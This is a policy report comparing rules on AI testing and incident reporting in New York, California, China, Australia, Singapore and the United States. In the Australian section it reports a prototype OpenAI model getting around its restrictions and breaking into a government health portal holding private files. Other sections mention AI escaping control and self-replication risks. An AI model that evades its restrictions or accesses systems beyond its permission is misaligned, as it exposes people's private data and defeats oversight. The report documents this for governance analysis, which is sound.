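New York's deadline is stricter. It is shorter, and under the text from the New York State Senate, the period begins when a developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by leaving its investigation unfinished. But early reports may contain little more than a guess about the cause.

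The new office can also make rules. According to PolicyRisk, it could require developers to follow up after an incident, which California leaves optional. It will keep incident reports confidential and send state leaders an anonymised summary each year from 2028. It may also accept federal rules as an alternative for incident reporting (Davis Polk's *New York joins California*), which would spare companies from filing the same report twice.

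New York requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but the penalty clause quoted by the New York State Senate mentions only large developers. A small company with a very capable model would therefore have to report incidents but would not be fined for failing to.

### Enforcement in 2026

The best-known accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model pursuing its own goals, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

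OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework required those safeguards only when high cyber capability was combined with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, and that it had no evidence of such autonomy. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Fortune, which reported the dispute, could not learn from the Attorney General's office whether there was an investigation, and it is unclear whether one ever began.

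The duty to comply allowed the Midas Project to point to a possible breach of the law, when before 2026 it could only have complained that OpenAI had broken a promise. But the dispute was about OpenAI's own wording, and a vaguer framework is harder to breach. Zhu found that companies often remove the numbers from their thresholds when they revise them. Google DeepMind, for instance, set one threshold at AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from its 2020–2024 pace, and later removed the "2x".

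SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework. So far there is no sign that this has made revisions clearer. In the three explained revisions that Zhu examined from before 2026, 60% of the changes were not clearly identified, compared with 67% in the five later ones. With so few revisions, the difference may be due to chance. The requirement may be the wrong one, since a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring a complete list of changes.

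xAI seems to have published no explanation at all for its June 2026 revision, which made 44 material changes. If xAI counts as a large frontier developer and did not publish a justification elsewhere, it is hard to see how this meets the 30-day rule. It also sits badly with xAI's promise in Seoul to give reasons for such changes.

New York's law has not taken effect, so nobody can have broken it yet. A state senator has already proposed an addition that addresses vague frameworks. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), introduced in May, would require the new office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI in early December 2026, none of which had become law or would override stronger state laws.

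## China's principles, ethical norms and safety framework

China's voluntary texts on AI resemble those of the OECD and UNESCO, but some of its binding rules set earlier checks and shorter deadlines than the AI laws of the EU, California and New York. A company must test a chatbot and file it with the authorities before offering it to the public, and the operator of a power grid has one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident. These Chinese rules mainly concern forbidden content and large disruptions to computer systems, so they do little about X-ray software that misses tumours.

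China's State Council aimed in its 2017 plan for AI to have an initial system of laws, ethical norms and security assessment by 2025, according to MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so translators often write "safety/security". A rule about *anquan* may concern injuries to patients, hacking, national security or all three.

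### The 2019 principles and the 2021 norms

In June 2019 a national committee of experts published eight principles for AI. One of them, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), is that AI should be "secure/safe and controllable". The text under this heading is only slightly more demanding than a statement that AI systems should be safe and reliable. AI systems should "gradually" become auditable and traceable under it, but developers are given no specific tasks or deadline. Its only provision on testing is a call to "form AI security assessment and management capabilities", which could mean a laboratory, a regulator or a training course. Another principle calls for notice of "possible risks and impacts" but doesn't mention harm that has already happened.

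In September 2021, the same committee issued more detailed norms for everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. Three articles in AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) deal with quality and failure.

| Article | What it adds to "AI should be safe" | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 15. Quality control | Suppliers monitor quality and "must not" sell products that fall below the quality standards | Which standards apply, and who checks |
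| 17. Emergency protection | Suppliers plan for emergencies and compensation, monitor their systems and respond promptly to users' feedback | What counts as an emergency, and how fast is prompt |
| 21. Feedback | Users report technical flaws, and even gaps in the law, and help to solve them | Whether to tell the supplier or an authority |

The article on quality control is the most forceful. The X-ray developer would break this norm by selling software that it knew worked badly on older scanners, provided that some quality standard covered them.

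Article 21 is unusual in giving users a duty to report, since most charters address developers and governments. It covers near misses, so a radiologist who catches a tumour that an AI tool missed should report the flaw even if the patient came to no harm. But the norms do not require the tool's supplier to warn other hospitals.

CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) notes that the norms include no enforcement method or punishments. The "must not" in article 15 is therefore still soft law.

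### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The clearest voluntary instructions are in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). TC260 is a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI. Its framework has separate guidelines for four groups:

- *Developers* should test regularly, set the objectives and scope beforehand, and use varied data that covers all kinds of application. They should write detailed test reports with plans for improvement, and be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version.
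- *Service providers* should monitor risks in real time and "promptly report safety and security incidents and vulnerabilities" to the competent authorities.
- *Users in key sectors*, such as government and health care, should audit their systems regularly and be able to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident. They should also record the occasions on which people reject the AI's decision, and analyse why.
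- *General users* should choose reputable providers and learn what a product can't do.

The record of rejected decisions is a very good idea. In a hospital it would be a log of near misses, including every tumour that the software missed and a radiologist caught, and the developer could use it to choose its next tests. However, the framework doesn't call on the hospital to send the log to anyone. The service provider has the duty to report incidents but may never hear of them. That duty has no deadline or threshold, and the developer's test reports have no stated reader outside the company.

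A separate chapter says that "we", presumably the authorities, should build a testing system based on levels of risk, and register AI systems that exceed a certain computing capacity or serve particular industries. They should also prepare emergency plans, hold drills, handle public complaints, and set up a way for developers and providers to report and share information on risks and threats. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) notes that high-level government plans for public safety and emergencies also began to mention AI safety in early 2025.

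### Version 2.0 and risk grading

TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the framework on September 15, 2025. According to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), the Cyberspace Administration guided the work, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed. This version isn't binding either.

The main addition is a way to grade risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on a system's setting, intelligence and scale of use. The X-ray software would probably score high for setting, low for general intelligence, and higher for scale as more hospitals bought it. The grade itself has no legal consequences, and Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". TC260 expects each sector's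 regulators to adapt the scheme, and within ten days of the release it invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard.

Version 2.0 also arranges its guidelines by stage of a system's life instead of by group. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 measures, such as checking outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment and keeping logs during operation. It also mentions shared databases of risks and channels for complaints. The new order makes it harder to overlook a stage but may make it less clear whether the developer or the hospital should act.

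For extreme situations, the framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" to let people stop a system that was escaping their control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state-owned China Daily, quotes a warning that future AI might replicate itself and compete with humanity for control. Version 1.0 of the framework had already mentioned this risk.

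The countermeasures are uneven. Sheehan and Singer found only a call for stronger assessment to address flaws that spread from open models to products built on them, and they considered this unsatisfying. The problem is important in China because many of its developers publish their models' weights and can't recall the copies after an incident.

TC260's texts tend to become more binding over time. Four months after version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 outlined the technical standards needed to implement it, and some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content took effect within the next nine months. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would.

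### The companies' safety commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to have red-teaming experts, who could all be company employees, test their models before every release or update. For large models, tests should concentrate on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on fields such as health care, finance and law. That would cover a chatbot that gives medical advice, a use that Western pledges about weapons and cyberattacks largely omit.

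The companies promised to find and report vulnerabilities in their infrastructure and to set up a response mechanism with clear responsibilities and improvements after each incident. They didn't specify who would receive the vulnerability reports. They also promised to tell the public about a model's capabilities, limitations and potential risks, but did not promise to disclose incidents.

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) found that the pledge closely resembled the Seoul commitments, sometimes word for word, but put no comparable emphasis on red lines. Signatories promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but not to stop if a model crosses them. Singer suggests that the government, which wanted AI to support the economy, may have seen red lines as too restrictive.

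He also argues that the pledge carries more weight than a Western one would, because the industry ministry guides the alliance. In 2019 and 2020, the alliance's working groups made recommendations that later became the basis for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company therefore has reason to treat a pledge to the alliance as advance notice of regulation.

An expanded version, the China AI Safety Commitments Framework, followed in July 2025. According to Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site, it added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. The state think tank behind the pledge said it would work with signatories on disclosure and on tests to verify what they do. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls the expansion slight. The verification could matter more than the new wording if the think tank publishes the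 results.

### Testing and filing before launch

The duty to test a chatbot before launch comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which have applied since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must go through a security assessment and a filing, and in practice this includes almost any public chatbot. The process has three main steps:

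1. The company assesses the service, or hires an outside firm to do so.
2. It submits the results and information about the model to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which can run tests of its own.
3. If the regulator accepts the filing, the service can open to the public and appears on an official list.

A company that builds its service directly on a model that has already passed can use a simpler registration.

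TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) set a pass mark, which the EU's Assessment List lacked. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

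The questions cover 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and nine concern discrimination. The bank must have at least 50 questions on each of these 17 risks, but only 20 on each of the other 14, which include inaccurate answers from services such as medical chatbots. A model could therefore get every medical question wrong and still pass if it did well on the questions about politics and discrimination.

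Filing has become routine. STCSM, Shanghai's science and technology commission, reported that 137 large models in the city had passed the filing process. But filing doesn't apply to X-ray software that a developer sells only to hospitals, because it is not a generative service for the public. Such software needs approval as a medical device.

### Reporting incidents within hours

China's Cybersecurity Law already required network operators to report incidents. The *Administrative Measures for National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*, in force since November 1, 2025, added fixed deadlines. Network operators include AI companies with online services and hospitals with computer networks.

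| Who has the incident | First report goes to | Latest time | Onward report of the gravest incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure | The regulator of their sector and the police | 1 hour | To national authorities within half an hour |
| Central government bodies | Their own department's cybersecurity office | 2 hours | To the Cyberspace Administration within 1 hour |
| Other network operators | The provincial Cyberspace Administration | 4 hours | To the national office within 1 hour |

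An operator that doesn't yet know the cause can report the basic facts first and add the rest later. Within 30 days of dealing with the incident, it must submit a full report on the causes, damage, response and lessons. This full report is probably more useful than the initial one for preventing a repeat.

The rules define an incident by its effects on networks, information systems, data or business applications. Possible causes include human actions and software defects as well as attacks. For example, if a faulty update to an AI model shut down a hospital group's booking system, the group might have to report it.

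The thresholds exclude most AI failures, however. Only incidents above the lowest grade need reporting, and near misses don't count. A leak of personal data on more than a million people qualifies, as does a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). One missed tumour falls far below these thresholds, and if the X-ray software ran normally but gave a wrong answer, it is doubtful whether there was a cybersecurity incident at all.

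Providers of generative AI services that discover illegal content must also stop the model from producing it, correct the problem (for instance, by retraining the model), and report it to the authorities. This duty has no minimum incident size, so a single forbidden answer about politics could trigger it. A wrong answer about a drug dose would trigger it only if the answer broke a law.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, makes ignoring incidents more expensive by raising the maximum fine for network security failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the most serious cases. The reporting measures also let authorities reduce or waive a penalty if the operator took reasonable precautions and reported as required, which gives companies some reason to report promptly.

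The amendment also added the law's first article on AI, under which the state supports AI research, improves ethical norms and strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision. This gives the 2021 norms some legal backing as a policy. But the article addresses the state, so a company that skips a safety test does not violate it.

Later changes in 2026 were mostly international. DigiChina's *Forum* describes the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, where Xi Jinping gave the keynote. The Cyberspace Administration and the state planning commission released a new AI initiative, and China established the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. It is unclear whether either will lead to common rules on testing or incidents.

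### What reaches the public

Nearly all of this information goes to the state. The incident measures require no public notice. The official list of filed AI services shows which ones passed but not their scores, so a buyer can't tell whether a chatbot barely reached 90%.

Affected people have somewhat better rights to be notified. The Cybersecurity Law requires a supplier that discovers a security flaw in its product to inform users as well as the authorities, and China's privacy law generally requires companies to notify people when their data leaks. Neither duty clearly covers a model that is merely inaccurate.

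Under Chinese rules from 2021, suppliers of network products must report a vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days, and researchers generally may not publish the details before a fix is available. This keeps the details from attackers, but the state learns of flaws it could also exploit, and researchers have little room to warn the public if a supplier ignores their findings. The rules concern conventional software, and how far they apply to a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is uncertain.

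Generative AI providers must have a channel for complaints, and members of the public can also complain to the authorities. A patient who suspected a medical chatbot of giving bad advice could therefore start an inquiry, but might never find out whether other people had made the same complaint.

### Stricter than Western soft law, or aimed at content?

Du's doctoral dissertation, *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), compares China with the EU, the United States and a body of technical standards. It describes the Chinese model as state-centred, with binding legislation and central planning. Binding legislation made up 37.9% of the references to regulatory approaches in the Chinese documents. Like counting the word "safety" in charters, counting these references is a poor measure of strictness. The filing process is better evidence, because a Chinese company that fails the security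 assessment can't lawfully open its chatbot to the public, whereas a US company that broke its White House pledge on red-teaming could still release its model.

Sheehan and Singer instead argue that control over politically sensitive content has been "the core driver" of China's binding AI rules. They consider data privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs supplementary concerns, and they don't expect the priority to change. Chinese commentators describe the rules' aims differently. Jiang quotes Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who says version 2.0 protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Wang's commentary appeared on the regulator's website, so it is a good guide to the official position but not an independent assessment.

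These views are compatible, and the rules support both. China enforces tests before release, which most Western soft law only recommends, but the test bank has more compulsory questions on politics than on accuracy. The regulator could also demand 50 questions on drug doses, as it can on subversion, and the reporting measures could add a threshold for injuries. Version 2.0's attention to weapons and loss of control suggests some movement in this direction, though Sheehan and Singer judge that China still gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks.

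## National principles in Australia, Singapore and the United States

The governments of Australia, Singapore and the United States all published voluntary AI principles that mention testing. Australia expanded its principles into detailed guidance, dropped a plan to make much of that guidance compulsory, and in November 2026 announced binding duties for frontier developers. Singapore kept its principles voluntary and built software for testing AI systems against them. The United States abandoned its principles in 2025 but still requires federal agencies to test some of the AI they use.

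### Australia: from one sentence to a set of practices

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) contains eight principles. The fifth, on reliability and safety, says that AI systems "should be monitored and tested" to check that they still work as designed, and that organisations should use "ongoing risk management" to address any problems they find. It also says that systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risks", but does not define the term. The OECD had used the same standard six months earlier, also without a definition.

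Checking a system against its intended purpose mainly tests reliability, so it can miss harm from software that works as intended. The principle also includes no call to report problems. The transparency principle lists regulators and accident investigators among those who need "responsible disclosure", but this means information about how a system works, not notice that it has failed.

Five companies agreed to try out the Australian government's AI principles: Microsoft, National Australia Bank, Commonwealth Bank, the telecommunications company Telstra and the software company Flamingo AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Businesses to trial Australian government’s AI principles*. The government reported that the companies found the principles relevant to organisations of any size but wanted more guidance on AI that involves outside suppliers. That request was reasonable, because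 a bank that buys a chatbot can hardly test how another company trained it. The pilot is weak evidence that the principles improve testing, because the companies were volunteers describing their own work.

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) met some of that request. It has ten "guardrails", written mainly for organisations that use AI, and many include advice on what to agree with suppliers. Guardrail 4 is about testing. A hospital that followed it when buying X-ray software would do roughly the following:

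1. Set acceptance criteria that are "specific, objective and verifiable", each linked to a possible harm. One might be that the software finds nine in ten tumours on every type of scanner the hospital owns. The hospital records why it chose that figure.
2. Test the software on representative scans that the developer did not use in training. For a system based on a large language model, the tests should include red-teaming.
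3. Write a report with the detailed results, the causes of any failures and the recommended repairs.
4. Have the person accountable for the system authorise its use once it meets all the criteria.
5. Keep checking the criteria after release, and give affected people a way to report problems.

The hospital still chooses its own thresholds, but an outsider who later saw its records could judge whether its reasons were sound. The standard is less strict about who audits a system. The development team should not lead the audit, but colleagues from another department could.

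Guardrail 8 covers information sharing between companies. Organisations that use AI should tell their suppliers about "issues, faults and incidents". A hospital, for example, would tell the developer about tumours its AI system missed.

### What the 2025 guidance added and removed

In October 2025 the National Artificial Intelligence Centre replaced the ten guardrails of the 2024 standard with six practices, which also apply to developers. Its *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) gives more detail than the standard about disclosure but less about how to test.

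| 2019 principle | 2024 standard | 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Systems are "tested" | Measurable criteria with thresholds and reasons; tests on data not used in training; a full report | "Clear acceptance criteria"; documented tests; written authorisation to deploy |
| Systems are "monitored" | Continuous checks against the criteria; ways for affected people to report harm | Performance measures for each system; regular reviews |
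| Problems are "addressed" | Analysis of causes and repairs; incidents shared with suppliers | Response plans for foreseeable harms; serious incidents reported to regulators "and/or the public" |

The main improvement, shown in the last cell of the table, is that organisations should report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "in a reasonable timeframe". Reporting near misses is "good practice". But the guidance doesn't define a serious incident, and its use of "and/or" lets an organisation choose whether to inform a regulator, the public or both. A developer could tell only a regulator, or only publish a vague blog post.

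Developers of general-purpose AI should also run safety evaluations that grow with their models' capabilities. Examples of what to test for include help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and ways to get around safeguards. An independent reviewer should review the testing for these systems and other higher-risk uses, but that reviewer may be "internal or external".

The update removed some useful guidance, though the National Artificial Intelligence Centre said it removed "redundant language". Three of the 2024 practices on criteria and test plans became a single practice, which doesn't mention thresholds, the reasons for choosing them, or data that the system has not seen in training. The last omission is serious because a developer that tests X-ray software on the scans used to train it will get excellent results but learn very little about how it will perform on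 new patients.

The guidance includes a table showing where each of the old practices appears in the new text. For the practice of telling suppliers about incidents, the table lists clause 4.5.4, which does not exist; the content is in clause 4.3.3. The error is minor, but a company checking whether it still had to share incidents could easily conclude that it did not.

The guidance is voluntary, and the centre cites a 2025 survey that suggests voluntary guidance has limited effect. Of the respondents, 78% agreed with statements about ethical AI performance, but only 29% had implemented the relevant practices.

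Australian government agencies have firmer instructions. The Digital Transformation Agency's *5. Reliability and safety* turns the 2019 principle into questions that agencies answer with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and an explanation. The first question is whether they can explain why their data suits the planned use. This is better than a plain checklist because an official who ticks "yes" must give a reason that others can challenge. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38*, part of a technical standard for government AI, agencies "must" test periodically after deployment, monitor safety and make sure operators know when to intervene. Private companies have no such instructions for the AI they sell outside government.

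### Compulsory guardrails, dropped and partly revived

In 2024 the Australian government also proposed compulsory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The first nine closely matched the voluntary ones, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Introduction to the standard*. The tenth would have required conformity assessments, which check whether a system meets the rules. The hospital's testing procedure could therefore have become a legal requirement, followed by a formal check.

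The government dropped this plan in its National AI Plan of December 2, 2025. *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, a summary by the law firm MinterEllison, described the new approach as light-touch and seemingly designed to speed up investment. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources justified the change in *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the plan, by saying that Australia's existing laws already cover many AI risks and that specialised regulators know their own fields best. The government also announced an AI Safety Institute to test emerging capabilities and advise those regulators, and said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

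The argument works fairly well for the X-ray software, because Australia's medicines regulator already oversees AI in medical devices. It works less well for products with no specialised regulator, or for harm that begins before a product exists. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called the decision "a major reversal". They thought avoiding big legal changes made sense given the plan's primary goal, but that doesn't establish whether it made people safer.

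The government changed course again within eight months. On July 15, 2026, it set up an Office of AI, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet describes as responsible for designing and legislating a national AI standard. The first subjects it listed were energy and water use by data centres and copyright protection for Australian creators; testing was not among them. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* said the government had evidently concluded that AI needs purpose-built regulation, and forecast legislation in early 2027.

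An incident then made safety a higher priority. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model, still in training, got around its restrictions and broke into a government portal for health statistics, including a section with private files. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, when it wrote to a general email address that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI would have struggled to defend three months as a "reasonable timeframe" under the 2025 guidance, but nobody could have penalised it for the delay. The government also seems to have had no obvious place for companies to send such reports.

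A rapid review produced 18 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them. One was to consider making AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and another was to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). On November 10, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new regulator and binding standards for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Companies would have to:

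- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
- rapidly notify the government of incidents;
- assess risks and keep disclosing their safety frameworks, as White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, adds.

The regulator could impose significant penalties. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) noted that the government had not set a date for introducing the legislation, so the early 2027 date that White & Case expected in July may not apply to these duties. The announcement did not specify what counts as an incident or how many hours or days "rapidly" allows.

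These duties would be stronger than the abandoned 2024 guardrails in that they would cover models still in development. But they would be much narrower, because they would apply only to developers of the most advanced models, while the guardrails covered high-risk uses of AI whoever developed it. For example, a company that sells recruitment software to Australian employers would have faced compulsory testing under the guardrails but would face none under the new duties.

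### Singapore: a heading each for testing and incidents

Singapore has relied on voluntary frameworks and practical tools. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government body responsible for digital industries, published the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI in May 2024 with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. The framework has nine headings, including one for testing and one for incident reporting, whereas most charters put testing under safety and barely mention incidents.

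The framework compares AI testing to financial auditing, in which outsiders verify what a company says about its accounts. It calls for common testing methods and benchmarks, and for independent, competent testers. In the longer term, it recommends international standards for the methods and a system for accrediting testers.

Singapore's text on external testing describes an industry the government hopes to build more than a duty for any particular developer. A company could accept all of it and still release a chatbot without an outside test. But building the industry first makes sense, because a government that required external testing before competent testers existed would get a lot of worthless certificates. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice had to include an exception for companies that can't find a suitable evaluator.

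The framework's guidance on incident reporting covers the time both before and after harm occurs. Beforehand, developers should let outsiders look for vulnerabilities and report them, for example through bug bounties. The framework adopts the software security practice of giving a developer time, typically 90 days, to repair a flaw before the details become public. After an incident, companies need internal procedures for reporting and repair. They might also notify the government and the public, depending on how serious the incident was and how large a part AI played.

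The 90-day custom suits a security hole that an attacker could exploit, but it is a poor fit for the X-ray software. If the software misses tumours on older scanners, there is no attacker to keep the information from, and hospitals need to know immediately so that they can stop relying on it for those patients.

The framework also suggests that companies report incidents to centres that share information across an industry, as they do with cyberattacks, so that other developers learn of flaws that might affect their own products. However, it leaves the definition of a severe incident for later and sets no deadline of its own, citing the EU's AI Act as one reference for legal reporting duties. It reasonably argues that reporting should be proportionate, but companies can't apply that principle until someone defines what counts as proportionate.

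### How AI Verify turns a principle into evidence

Singapore launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit, in 2022. It covers 11 principles and lists safety, security and robustness separately, so a company can't treat a good result on one as evidence for all three.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) is a 71-page example of the report a company gets at the end of the process. Prepared for the placeholder "ABC Company", it assesses a model that sorts people by credit risk, using technical tests of how the system performs and "documentary evidence" of how the company developed and deployed it.

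Robustness is the easiest of the three principles to follow from start to finish, because the toolkit can measure it directly. For X-ray software, the steps would be:

1. *Principle.* The system should keep working when its inputs are unusual or somebody tampers with them.
2. *Test.* The company loads the model and a set of labelled scans into the toolkit, which makes altered copies of the scans, for example by adding blur or noise.
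3. *Measurement.* The toolkit runs the model on both sets and compares the results. The software might classify 94% of the original scans correctly but only 81% of the blurred ones.
4. *Documents.* The company answers questions about its procedures, such as whether it has planned for unexpected inputs, and describes the records that support each answer.
5. *Report.* The toolkit puts the figures and answers together in a report that the company can show to a hospital.

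A hospital with old scanners would learn more from the fall of 13 percentage points than from any statement that the software is robust. But artificial blur only roughly imitates an old scanner, which may distort images in other ways, so the hospital should still ask for results from its own machines.

Safety and security are assessed from documents alone. For safety, a company might answer that it has assessed the risks of each use and cite its risk register. The register's existence doesn't show that the assessment was right, and a developer that never thought of older scanners could give the same answer in good faith. The original toolkit measured only robustness, fairness and explainability, probably because safety is much harder to reduce to a number that means the same thing for a credit model and an X-ray reader.

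AI Verify also sets no pass mark. The AI Verify Foundation says a tested system is not guaranteed to be free of risk or bias, and it leaves readers to decide whether 81% is good enough. China's test for chatbots, by contrast, sets fixed limits that every service must meet. Singapore's approach can cover many more kinds of system, but it requires buyers who understand the figures. A company runs the toolkit itself on data it has chosen, so the testing is not external unless the company brings in someone else. The company may also keep a bad report private.

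### What the assurance pilots found

Singapore tried out external testing in 2025 through its Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Participants tested complete applications instead of the underlying models, which matters because a model that does well in general may still fail once a hospital connects it to its own records and instructions.

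Four practical lessons came out of the pilot:

- *Choose the risks that matter in context.* A tool that summarises medical notes and one that answers bank customers can fail in very different ways, so a general benchmark is of limited use to either.
- *Expect to create test data.* Participants did not have suitable data ready, and it took both people and AI to produce realistic and difficult cases.
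- *Test the steps inside an application as well as the final answer.* A wrong summary might result from retrieving the wrong document, and the output alone may not reveal this.
- *Use AI models to grade answers, but carefully.* They make it possible to check thousands of answers, though people need to design the grading and check samples of it.

The second lesson is the most important for principles documents. UNESCO wants systems to be "broadly tested" and Google promises "rigorous" testing, but the pilot suggests that even willing organisations with expert help must do a lot of work before they can run a meaningful test. A company that allows little time for testing will probably use whatever data is at hand.

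The pilot can't show how common dangerous flaws are, because the participants volunteered and were presumably more careful than average. It also focused on how to test, so it provides little information about what companies do after a bad result. In July 2025, Singapore followed it with a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which also accepts AI agents.

### Singapore's framework for AI agents

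AI agents carry out tasks by using other software, so they need different tests from chatbots. Testers have to check what agents do as well as what they write. In January 2026 Singapore published the voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which has four parts: limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, using technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

Organisations should test whether an agent completes its task, follows their policies and uses its tools correctly. They should repeat the tests in realistic conditions, since an agent may take a different route each time, and they should test agents that work together both individually and as a group. For example, a hospital might have one agent that books scans and another that sends letters to patients. Each could pass its own test, but the second could still send a letter about a scan that the first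 had cancelled.

The framework also recommends releasing agents gradually, monitoring them and deciding beforehand which actions need a person's approval. Limiting an agent's access is perhaps the most valuable measure, because it reduces the damage from failures nobody thought to test for. For example, an agent with read-only access to the appointment system can't cancel a patient's scan.

This advice would have been relevant to OpenAI's break-in at the Australian portal, where a model got past its restrictions. But it is aimed mainly at organisations that deploy agents, and a developer training a new model could reasonably think that much of it doesn't apply to them. The monitoring it recommends for incidents mostly serves the organisation's own staff. The 2024 framework would give a hospital in Singapore more help in working out whom to tell about a misbehaving agent, though it doesn't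 set a threshold or deadline for reporting.

### The United States: a bill of rights that bound nobody

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. The first of its five principles is that people should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems. Under this principle, systems "should undergo pre-deployment testing, risk identification and mitigation, and ongoing monitoring", and the possible outcomes should include not deploying a system or withdrawing it. Independent evaluation "should be performed and the results made public whenever possible".

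A longer companion text explained what this would involve. Tests should resemble the conditions in which people will use the system and take account of the staff who operate it. Developers should compare its performance with that of the people or procedures it would replace. Independent evaluators, such as researchers, journalists and auditors, should have access to the system and samples of its data. Public reports should cover the test results and be written in plain language.

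One of its examples was a commercial model that hundreds of hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An independent study found that the model performed worse than its designer had claimed and gave so many false alarms that staff might ignore the real ones. A test on stored patient records could have revealed the weaker performance, but probably only a trial with working staff would have revealed the risk of ignored alarms.

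The Blueprint set a higher standard for external testing than Australia or Singapore did, since it named outsiders who should have access and expected publication "whenever possible". That phrase left a loophole but still made publication the normal case. The Blueprint was weaker on incidents, because its reports were to describe systems and their monitoring, and it set no deadline for disclosing a particular failure.

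The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights also had no legal force. A notice at the front described it as non-binding and not a statement of US government policy. Despite its title, it created no rights, so a patient harmed by the sepsis model's errors could not have sued under it.

Federal policy stopped treating the Blueprint as a goal after the Trump administration took office on January 20, 2025. The administration removed the document from the White House website, though the National Archives' copy of the Biden site still includes it. The Blueprint was not binding, so it did not need to be repealed. President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on the day he took office, and three days later he ordered a review of the policies that had followed from it.

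### The testing duties that survived

Some of the Blueprint's ideas had already become rules for federal agencies. In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memo that required agencies to test AI that could affect people's safety or rights. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with memo M-25-21. The new memo puts much more emphasis on adopting AI quickly, but it keeps minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

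| Subject | Blueprint, 2022 | Budget office memo, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Anyone whose automated systems could significantly affect the public | Federal agencies that use high-impact AI |
| Before use | Tests in conditions close to real use | Tests, a plan for reducing risks and an impact assessment |
| Independent check | Outsiders with access to the system | A reviewer inside the agency who did not develop the system |
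| If the system falls short | Consider not using it | Stop using it, unless a waiver applies |
| What the public sees | Evaluation results "whenever possible" | A list of AI uses and summaries of waivers |

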